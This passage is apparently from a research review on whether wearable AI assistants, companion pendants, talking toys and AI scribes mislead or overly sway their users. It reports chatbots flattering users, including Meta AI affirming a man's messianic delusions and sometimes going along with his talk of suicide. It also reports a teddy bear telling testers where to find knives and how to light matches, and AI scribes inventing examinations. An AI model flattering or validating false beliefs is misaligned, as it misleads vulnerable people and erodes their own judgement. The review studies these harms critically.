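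Pulipaka and colleagues report the most alarming figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models. They used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones. The result shows that stored memories can cause flattery in nearly every model, but not how often they do so in normal use.

### A complaint about a colleague

In a hypothetical case, Ana wears a pendant that records her conversations. At a meeting, her colleague Tom shows a chart she made, and she leaves thinking he took the credit. She emails the whole team to complain. That evening she asks her assistant, "Was I wrong to send that email?"

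Without stored context, the model has only Ana's description of the day. It might well tell her that she had reason to be annoyed but should have spoken to Tom first. If it also has notes from three weeks of conversations at home, such as "Tom takes credit for Ana's work" and "Ana is trying to be more assertive", it might instead congratulate her on standing up for herself.

If Ana's question were like those Jain and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro would find no fault with her about 30% of the time without a profile and about 75% of the time with one. GPT 5.1 would do so about 41% of the time either way. These figures are a rough guide, since the students' profiles didn't contain weeks of complaints about the other person in the dispute. Such complaints could well push the answer further in her favor.

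They could also push it further for good reasons. If Tom really has done this four times, a public complaint is easier to defend, and an adviser who knows the history should answer differently. A changed verdict therefore doesn't prove sycophancy.

Ana's notes contain only her side, and may repeat it many times. Suppose the odds that Tom habitually takes credit start at even, and that one complaint from Ana doubles them. After *k* separate incidents, the odds are 2^*k* to 1, so the probability is 67% after one incident and 97% after five. But if Ana complained about the same meeting on five different evenings, the probability should stay near 67%, because the repeats add almost no evidence. A language model doesn't do this calculation, but five notes about one meeting could sway it much as five separate incidents would, particularly if the software didn't record that they all concerned the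 same event.

### If the pendant was in the meeting

The same device could also be the only adviser with more than Ana's side of the story. Suppose the pendant recorded the meeting, and the transcript shows that Tom said "Ana made this" as he put up the chart, but Ana was looking for a file and missed it. A friend relying on Ana's account could only sympathise, but the assistant could tell her what Tom said, and she could apologise before he read the email.

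In one version of their test, Bensal and colleagues gave the simulated user the right view and looked at questions the model got wrong without context. With stored notes, the model switched to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of such moral dilemmas and 38% to 43% of such science questions. Accurate notes can therefore correct a model about as readily as mistaken ones mislead it.

That is encouraging, but in those tests the user supplied the accurate information. To help Ana, the assistant would have to use a transcript to contradict the person it is talking to. A direct test would give a model both her account and an accurate record of the meeting, and count how often it told her she was mistaken.

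The device also has to keep the record. A memory system that keeps mostly what the wearer said would lose Tom's three words, just as Mem0 lost the assistant's corrections, and a device that stores only summaries may have no recording to check. The pendant also picks up only what happens near Ana. If Tom had credited her in a message to their manager, wearing it all day would not have helped her.

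Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to be cautious about letting an assistant contradict its owner. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the AI that took their side. An assistant that tells its owner she misheard and offers to play the recording might be more useful but less popular.

### A man with smart glasses

In the best-known report of flattery involving a wearable, *A Man Bought Meta’s AI Glasses, and Ended Up Wandering the Desert*, Harrison Dupré describes the delusions of Daniel, an experienced software architect who bought Ray-Ban Meta glasses in January 2024. Daniel talked to the assistant while he cooked or sat by the pool, soon for hours a day. Over about six months, he came to believe that he was a messianic figure called the Omega and that aliens would collect him from the Utah desert, where he drove at night to wait for them. He quit his job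 and withdrew most of his retirement savings.

The transcripts Daniel provided contain clear examples of sycophancy. When he declared that he was the Omega, Meta AI called it "a profound declaration". When he compared his experiences to those of Buddha and Jesus, it agreed. When he wrote about ending his life, it sometimes gave him the number of a crisis line, but more often it went along with what he said. Psychiatrists who read some of the messages found the sycophancy concerning.

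The glasses' contribution is much less clear. From April 2024 Daniel also used Meta AI in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and every quoted message whose source Harrison Dupré identifies came from WhatsApp or Messenger. Daniel was isolated, had moved house, was sleeping much less, and had stopped drinking the year before. His family says he had no history of mania or psychosis. Still, lost sleep and hours of excited conversation can be early signs of a breakdown as well as causes of one.

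A single case can't show whether the glasses raise the risk of psychosis, because some people who buy them would become ill anyway. If one adult in 10,000 developed a first psychosis each year (an invented rate), two million owners would include about 200 such people a year, and some of them would talk to their glasses about it. To find out whether the glasses raise the risk, researchers would have to compare owners with similar people who use the same assistant on a phone. The glasses might raise it by making the assistant easier to reach throughout the day. Daniel said he wore glasses all the time anyway, so he could speak to the AI whenever he wanted.

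### Flattery in 1.5 million conversations

The best figures on how common such conversations are come from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Anthropic's summary gives the approximate frequencies.

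| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The cases range from mild, such as leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected, to severe, such as confirming a user's belief in a government plot against him. When a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, the most common reason was sycophantic validation, and the model seldom invented false information. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values on the AI's advice, typically by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are underestimates, because people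 rarely come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

These rates are per conversation, and a wearer may have many. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, someone who has ten conversations a day would have nearly three severe cases of reality distortion a year. That average is misleading for most people, because the pattern mostly involves users who repeatedly ask for guidance on personal and emotional matters. The rate could also be too low for wearables, since people are unlikely to buy a pendant to help them write code. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where problems were very rare, while about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for problems.

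The users actively sought guidance, asking "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the answer. Much of this is deference, and Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy would not be enough to stop it. Severe emotional attachment, which companion devices may encourage, appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, and those conversations were more likely than others to involve disempowerment.

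In a separate set of conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether Claude's behaviour changed or whether different people were leaving ratings about different things.

Users gave a thumbs up to these conversations more often than to others. Approval was below average when people seemed to have acted on the AI's value judgements or scripts. But people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations favourably, so training a model on those ratings would reward the answers that misled them.

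## Do companion pendants and talking toys make users more trusting?

Some AI companions make users more attached to them, but there is little evidence that this makes users accept more wrong advice. The main experiments lasted up to four weeks and tested chatbots, not pendants or toys. In one of the largest, a warmer chatbot clearly increased users' attachment but only slightly increased their self-reported reliance. In the best-known case of people following a machine that had just made mistakes, the machine was a robot they had met minutes earlier.

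### Devices sold as company

The Friend pendant is the clearest example of a wearable sold as a companion. According to Dezeen's *Wearable Friend device aims to fight loneliness with AI companionship*, the original listened to its wearer through the day and sent text messages about what was happening. Its first advert showed lonely-looking young people pressing the pendant, telling it how they felt and smiling at its replies (Fortune, 2024). The video had 23.7 million views on X. By October 2025, however, the company had sold about 3,000 pendants and shipped only 1,000, according to Roytburg (2025), in *I tried the viral AI ‘Friend’ necklace everyone’s talking about*.

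A new version of the Friend pendant, announced in July 2026, talks through a speaker and costs $249, up from $129. Wright (2026), in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*, reports that each pendant has a single personality, which the owner can't adjust. The company promises never to send an update "intended to erase its identity". But the pendant's memories of its owner last only 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month, according to Popa (2026), in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*. The Gadgeteer (2026) points out that wearing a pendant in public is very different when it speaks unprompted, in a voice its owner didn't choose, than when it sends texts.

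*OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's planned speaker has a camera, other sensors and a battery that lets its owner carry it from room to room. It would draw on personal information such as emails, and some of its parts would move on their own to make it seem alive. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that it is meant to behave like a humanlike companion. OpenAI hasn't released it, so any claim about how it affects its owners is a guess.

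AI pets can be companions without giving advice. Casio's Moflin, a small furry robot, responds to handling with squeaks and wriggles. Its owner may become very fond of it, but it can't give them wrong answers because it can't talk.

### Reviewers who didn't make friends

Roytburg wore the original Friend pendant for two weeks and found it more tiresome than persuasive. It often misheard her, usually took seven to ten seconds to reply, and forgot her name after about ten days. It also mistook other people's conversations for remarks addressed to it. During a meeting with her manager, it texted her as though the manager had just approved of the pendant.

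The pendant was of little use when she most wanted help. Her partner broke up with her on a call while she was wearing it, and Schiffmann, the company's founder, had once told her such a device would be invaluable during a break-up. When she asked the pendant for advice, it said it had caught only "fragments" of the call and asked her to explain what had happened, and she put it in her bag.

Other reviewers found the pendant rude or awkward to wear. Tangermann's *New AI Necklace Listens Constantly* describes an early version that complained about its owner, and quotes a description of it as "an incredibly antisocial device to wear". When ShelfMAG's reviewer asked about the battery three times in two days, the pendant replied, "Wow, you ask that a lot." The reviewer then wore it to a party and wrote about that under the heading "Public Humiliation". Schiffmann told Roytburg that he had toned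 down the personality after complaints, but she thought she would have preferred the ruder version.

These reviews are evidence against the idea that people easily become attached to anything that listens and replies. But journalists testing a gadget for a week or two are unlikely to be its most devoted users, and some of the problems were technical, so better microphones and faster replies could remove much of the irritation.

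By contrast, a woman in one of Friend's own publicity videos, described by Wright, seems sincerely attached to her pendant, which she calls Vector. She recalls waking up in hospital after a seizure, with cuts on her face, and thinking, "Oh no, I hope Vector's okay." However, the company chose which customers to feature, and the video doesn't show whether she takes Vector's advice.

### From fondness to deference

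Attachment to a device could lead people to accept more of its errors. They may ask it for more advice because they enjoy talking to it, and they may check that advice less because they think of it as a friend.

Companion devices have several features that could make users more trusting: a voice, a lasting character, a shared history, conversations in which the owner discloses personal things, and sometimes a body. An experiment showing that one of these features makes people like an AI more doesn't show that they follow more of its advice. People can also ask a device for advice without liking it, as Roytburg did with her pendant, which she found annoying.

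### Four weeks of typing or talking

The fullest test of voice is a randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, through the ordinary app on a phone or computer rather than a wearable.

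Some participants typed to ChatGPT, while others spoke to it and heard either a neutral voice or an engaging one, which was more expressive and had instructions to be more emotionally responsive. The researchers also gave some participants personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, and others impersonal ones, such as how historical events had shaped technology. The rest could talk about anything.

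The table compares the three modes. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it. The differences in loneliness and dependence are adjusted for how people scored earlier in the study and how long they used the chatbot.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily use | 4.35 min | 5.56 min | 6.16 min |
| Loneliness compared with text (1 to 4) | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
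| Emotional dependence compared with text (1 to 5) | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |

People who talked to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences are tiny, but they go against the common assumption that a humanlike voice creates attachment. Typed conversations were also more emotional, and participants disclosed more about themselves in them, perhaps because nobody nearby could overhear. People wearing a talking pendant in public would have the same reason to disclose less.

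Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot may make voice look better than it is. People who used voice talked for longer, and people who used the chatbot more tended to do worse. Comparing people with equal amounts of use leaves out any effect voice has by encouraging them to keep talking.

Heavy use was associated with worse outcomes than either voice was. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with 0.10 points more emotional dependence, 0.03 points more loneliness and 0.05 points less contact with other people (on a scale of 0 to 5). Among heavier users, the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared. As use increased, contact with other people fell more steeply with the neutral voice than with text, and compulsive or harmful use of the chatbot rose more steeply.

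The researchers assigned people to text or voice, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Someone having a bad month might have used the chatbot more often, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. Adjusting for participants' initial loneliness doesn't solve this problem, because their lives could have changed during the study.

Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and the average participant spent about two and a half hours with the chatbot over the month. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a companion that someone talks to on and off all day. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was ChatGPT, the holidays or the season.

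The main outcomes didn't include whether people followed ChatGPT's advice. The closest result is that participants who trusted it more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers measured trust only then, so trust could have led to dependence or the other way round.

### A warmer character

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that varied a chatbot's character and asked people about reliance. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal signals to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four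 weeks.

The table shows how much higher the warm versions scored than the cold ones on 100-point scales.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
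| Finding it helpful | No detectable difference |

A warm character increased attachment and, to a much smaller extent, reliance. The reliance score combines acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, so someone could score higher by wanting more of these discussions without following any more advice. Both measures are self-reported, and the researchers didn't count how often participants followed wrong advice.

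The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's character did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed government policy. One would expect part of this gap with any AI, since a conversation about someone's marriage gives them more to act on than one about transport policy.

Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and created the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues consider this combination of liking the AI less and wanting it more an early sign of dependence. About 23% of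 participants showed it, and the researchers estimate that a warm character added one such person for every 23 who used it. Warm characters had no detectable effect on loneliness or mental health.

Companion chatbots may be less habit-forming than such results suggest. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

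### What a shared history adds

Owners of the Friend pendant pay a subscription for it to remember them for more than a month. Memory is also the feature tested most directly for whether it makes people accept bad suggestions. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the participant.

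People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but no more so when it remembered them. After the last session, the researchers asked them for alternative uses of a household object and told them that part of a bonus depended on giving plausible answers. They could take suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did.

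They did accept more of the plausible suggestions, but only by about half a suggestion on average. This result was exploratory, so it could easily be due to chance, and accepting a good suggestion isn't overreliance. The impossible suggestions may also have been too easy to spot. A shared history might matter more when the advice could be right. If a user asks whether to forgive a sister, for example, the chatbot's knowledge of the family seems like a reason to believe it.

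In all three groups, participants became slightly more willing to take the chatbot's relationship advice from session to session. After the first session, participants in both personalised groups were less willing to take it than those in the group without personalisation. The chatbot with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its instructions to personalise its answers caused the difference. People may dislike an adviser that presumes to know them too early.

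Kirk and colleagues also varied the AI's memory, which mostly made no difference. Memory moved people about three points towards seeing the AI as a friend, compared with 14.5 for a warm character. Participants plainly noticed when the AI remembered them, so the effect wasn't weak because the memory failed. But both trials used memories of conversations that people had chosen to have with a chatbot. A pendant that remembers their arguments with other people might affect them differently.

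Memory may do more to encourage disclosure. In the DeepMind study, people shared more personal details in their messages over the five days, and the increase was faster with the chatbot that had memory. Participants who used that chatbot didn't report more intimate conversations than the others did. A companion could therefore collect more information about its owner without the owner noticing, and the earlier experiments on stored context suggest that some models would use this information to flatter.

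### Going back to the same adviser

Confiding in an AI might also make people more likely to choose one next time. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would prefer to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

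Most of this gap came from the people assigned to a human, among whom the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 46%. The sample sizes imply that about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had wanted one to begin with, so their preference hardly changed. A short conversation with a stranger therefore seems to have changed people's preferences more than one with a chatbot did, and the gap is weak evidence that a few minutes with an AI persuades people to prefer it.

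Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences in the four-week ChatGPT trial. Participants did shift towards AI and away from humans for personal matters, but only when their daily conversations had become personal. However, people assigned personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who could talk about anything, so preferring to confide in an AI is evidently different from depending on it emotionally.

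Flattery can have a similar effect on preferences. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), three weeks with a flattering AI rather than a neutral one reduced people's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood explained more of the shift than feeling certain did.

Friends often provide a second opinion on a pendant's advice, so it matters if users confide in the pendant instead. Someone who asks her pendant whether to leave her job and then mentions it to a friend may hear an objection that the pendant didn't raise. If she stops mentioning such things to friends, she loses that check even if she trusts the pendant no more than before. But these studies measured whom people said they would ask, not whether they stopped asking their friends.

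### Following a robot through smoke

A physical body might make a machine more persuasive. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room in a university building. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

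All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed its directions even when it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

This experiment, which took place in a real building, is strong evidence that people may follow a machine soon after seeing it fail. But nobody had become attached to the robot. The researchers suggest that it acted as an authority figure in an emergency, when people had little time to think. In their earlier computer simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

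Following the robot was also a fairly reasonable choice in the main experiment. It pointed to a real exit, and a volunteer could suppose that a rescue robot knew of a closer or safer way out. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still know the right fire exit. The follow-up with the blocked room is a better test of overreliance, but only a handful of people took part.

The experiment didn't compare the robot with a loudspeaker or phone giving the same directions, so it doesn't show how much the robot's body contributed. A similar comparison would be worth making for OpenAI's speaker. Owners could get identical advice, including some mistakes, from a version whose parts move and one whose parts stay still. If they liked the moving version more but followed mistakes from both equally often, the movement would have increased attachment without increasing deference.

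### The teddy bear and the matches

Children know less than adults, so they are less able to catch a toy's mistakes, and they may be less likely to check a second source. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of several AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, had the worst results. It told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its safeguards tended to weaken as conversations grew longer, which is worrying because a child may talk to a toy for an afternoon.

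FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety review, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy resumed sales later that month. The quick response suggests that publicity can change what a toy maker does, but it came after the bear was on sale.

PIRG's testers were adults looking for failures. They showed that a toy could give a child dangerous information, but not how often it would do so in ordinary play or whether children would act on it.

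An older experiment shows that children can defer to robots even when the robots contradict what they see. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues asked people to judge which of several lines matched another in length, where the answer was obvious. Some participants first heard a group of small humanoid robots all give the same wrong answer. Children aged seven to nine answered 87% correctly on their own and 75% with the robots present, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults did not go along with the robots.

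The children still gave the right answer most of the time. They also faced several robots that all agreed, whereas a child at home usually has one toy, and they hadn't spent weeks playing with the robots and growing fond of them. A favourite bear might be more persuasive than a group of unfamiliar robots, or a child who hears it make silly mistakes every day might learn to ignore it. Researchers could test this by lending each child a talking toy for a month and having it give a few harmless wrong answers at the beginning and end, such as the wrong name for an animal in a picture book.

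## Can people supervise what a device writes and does for them?

People can supervise what a device writes and does for them to some extent, but they miss mistakes, and few studies have counted how many. Someone who gets advice can decide not to follow it. When a device writes a record or an email for her, oversight means correcting the record before other people rely on it, or stopping the email before it goes out. The best evidence comes from studies of doctors who use AI to write their notes. There is much less evidence on worn assistants that act for their users, and the two main studies had 12 and 11 participants.

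### The scribe in the consulting room

A clinical scribe records a consultation, usually through a phone or computer in the room. Software transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note covering the patient's history, the examination and the plan. The doctor reads, edits and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the medical record. This is probably a favourable case for human review of ambient capture, because the reviewer is a trained professional with a legal duty to check the note.

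Doctors have good reasons to want an AI scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 238 physicians used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no detectable difference. Both scribe groups reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, though the trial wasn't mainly designed to test this. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which may be why they saved so little time.

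*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a Wisconsin trial in which 66 clinicians began using a scribe from the company Abridge in three waves, in random order. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Clinicians also saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. They seemed to work less after hours too, but that result was not statistically significant after the researchers removed extreme values.

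Scribes save a modest amount of time and seem to make doctors feel noticeably better. The second effect is harder to measure because the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and those pleased with the new tool may have reported less burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pools such studies, rates the evidence that scribes save time as low-certainty.

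### An examination over the telephone

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and looked for mistakes in the resulting 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. Some were recordings of doctors with actors, and the researchers wrote others. Software proposed thousands of possible errors, two AI models tried to refute each of the more important ones, and the researchers counted only those that survived.

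By this standard, 31% of the notes contained at least one error. Many of the errors concerned allergies or medication. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then took it back, but two scribes recorded it as given.

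The 31% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample with a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share of proposed errors that still counted as errors rose from 9% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital that reads "one note in three" in a sales brochure or a newspaper therefore needs to ask what counted as an error.

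Judging an AI scribe also requires knowing how many mistakes doctors make without one. One vendor's study, cited by Fox and colleagues, found invented information in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. In another comparison, summarised in HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026), notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than notes by human note-takers on five standard cases.

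*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful figures from real clinics. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts. They found something missing in 18% of the rated drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that was wrongly included or credited to the wrong person in 9%. About 5% had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when that was never the plan.

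Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch in review. If a draft wrongly says "patient has diabetes", the doctor can see the mistake, but if it leaves out the patient's weight loss, nothing on the page reminds the doctor to add it. The physicians in this study typically rated their notes from memory about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed some omissions themselves.

### What the doctor's signature catches

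Official guidance treats the doctor's review as the main protection against these errors, according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of regulators' documents. It is less clear whether review works well enough for that role.

At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft, and they left 15% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69% of words. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The true number is probably lower, because doctors are more likely to leave a draft alone when it is good. But a doctor can also edit a note and still miss a serious error in it.

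How much people edit an AI's draft is a poor measure of how well they check it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an AI system that interviewed patients and wrote notes and a message to the patient, which a physician then had to approve. The physicians often edited the notes, in many cases to shorten them. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited versions and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. Some edits do address substance. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians added expressions of doubt to AI drafts more often than they removed them, which suggests that the drafts were worded too confidently.

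In PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 typed patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the physicians missed most of these errors. They had never met the patients, so they couldn't check the drafts against their memory of a visit, as they could with a scribe's note.

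In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) studied the introduction of Abridge's AI scribe in a large American health network. Physicians accepted 80% to 90% of the scribe's text without changes, and those with more experience using it accepted a larger share and rated the notes slightly higher. Aslim and colleagues, who had administrative support from Abridge, interpret this as learning. Physicians may, for example, have learned to say their findings aloud so that the scribe would record them. But the same pattern would appear if physicians were checking the notes less carefully. Comparing the number of errors in the notes doctors signed in their first and twelfth months with the scribe would help to distinguish the two explanations.

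### One error, several notes

An error the doctor misses can reappear in later notes. Abridge's scribe uses notes from earlier visits when it writes a new one. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee warns that the next AI summary may treat a mistake in an old note as confirmed history. The doctor's signature makes this worse, because a later reader will assume that somebody checked the note.

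At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". A doctor who reads that line the same day will probably remember the decision, but a colleague who reads it three months later has no memory of it.

The colleague could compare the note with the recording if it still existed. Abridge lets a doctor highlight any passage in a note and see the part of the transcript behind it, which makes checking much easier. But in the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the company keeps the audio and transcript for only 30 days, after which the note is the only record of the visit.

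Writing a note can also help a doctor think about the patient. Yazdany uses the scribe for a patient's history but writes the assessment and plan herself, because she works out what to do as she writes them. A primary care study described in Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* (2026) gives some support to her caution. Notes written with scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but those patients received fewer diagnoses and less treatment. The researchers suggest that automation may make doctors less active, as autopilot did with pilots. A more mundane explanation is that scribes record mild symptoms that a busy doctor would have left out and that often need no treatment. The study wasn't an experiment, so it can't show which explanation is right.

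### Police reports and the missing draft

Police officers in the United States have a similar tool. In 2024 Axon, a maker of body cameras, launched Draft One, which transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to draft the report. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text and signs it.

The time savings are doubtful here too. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with a police department in New Hampshire, found that officers with the software wrote reports no faster than officers without it.

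A body camera, like a pendant, records whatever is within earshot. In Heber City, Utah, AI software drafted a report stating that an officer had turned into a frog, because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. An officer would notice that error before signing, but could more easily miss a draft that attributed a passenger's words to the driver, which could matter a lot in court.

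An officer who edits a police report drafted by software is editing an account of their own conduct. They have more reason to correct a draft that makes a search look unlawful than one that makes it look better than it was. This was equally true when officers wrote the reports themselves, but an officer under cross-examination can now blame the software for a false sentence, and a defence lawyer may have no way to find out whether the officer or the software wrote it.

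People's ability to check what AI wrote in a police report depends on whether the police keep the AI's draft. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Axon deliberately designed Draft One, its AI tool for writing police reports, not to store the original draft. An Axon product manager had said that storing drafts would create more disclosure problems for police departments and prosecutors. California passed a law the same year that requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report and to say that they used AI.

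Without the draft, a lawyer can still compare the final report with the video. But nobody can measure how much officers edit the drafts, as the hospitals did with doctors, or tell whether a department's officers are signing them unread.

### When the device remembers it differently

Personal memory devices produce the same kind of record with much less supervision. The Limitless pendant recorded its owner's conversations and turned them into searchable transcripts and summaries. A doctor has a duty to read each note, usually on the same day, but someone who wears a pendant may have dozens of conversations a day and no reason to read any of the summaries until people disagree about what somebody said.

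The first source of error is the transcript. In Abridge's own tests on medical conversations, its speech recognition got 12.7% of words wrong, though it caught 97% of medical terms. Competing systems did worse. Recognition is easier when the microphone is close to the speaker's mouth. The Microsoft ring described below kept its error rate under 5% at distances up to 125 centimetres. A pendant is often much further from other people than from its owner, so it may well record the other side of an argument less accurately.

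Some of these mistakes are harmless because they are absurd. Dutch cardiologists report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun.

Fluent mistakes are more dangerous. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings tested. Nearly 40% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence nobody had mentioned. Newer systems may do this less often.

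The summary can then add its own errors. Suppose a man tells his sister on the phone, "I'll pay for the flights. No, wait, I'll pay for mine." Her pendant's summary records that he will pay for the flights, keeping a statement he took back, as happened with the clinician's treatment. Four months later she remembers the call only vaguely but has a precise, dated summary of it. Her brother has to rely on his memory because the record is on her device, where he can't see it.

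She would usually be right to believe the summary. Suppose (with invented numbers) that she misremembers 20% of such details after four months and that the summary gets 5% wrong, independently of her. When the two disagree and one of them must be right, the summary is right about 83% of the time, so if she always sides with it, she will give up a correct memory in about one disagreement out of six. The calculation also assumes that she recalls the detail before she reads the summary.

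Reading a device's summary of an event before trying to recall it may change what a person remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked some of them misleading questions. People questioned by a chatbot that confirmed and elaborated on their wrong answers formed more than three times as many false memories as people asked no misleading questions, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same misleading questions in a survey. A week later the false memories were just as numerous.

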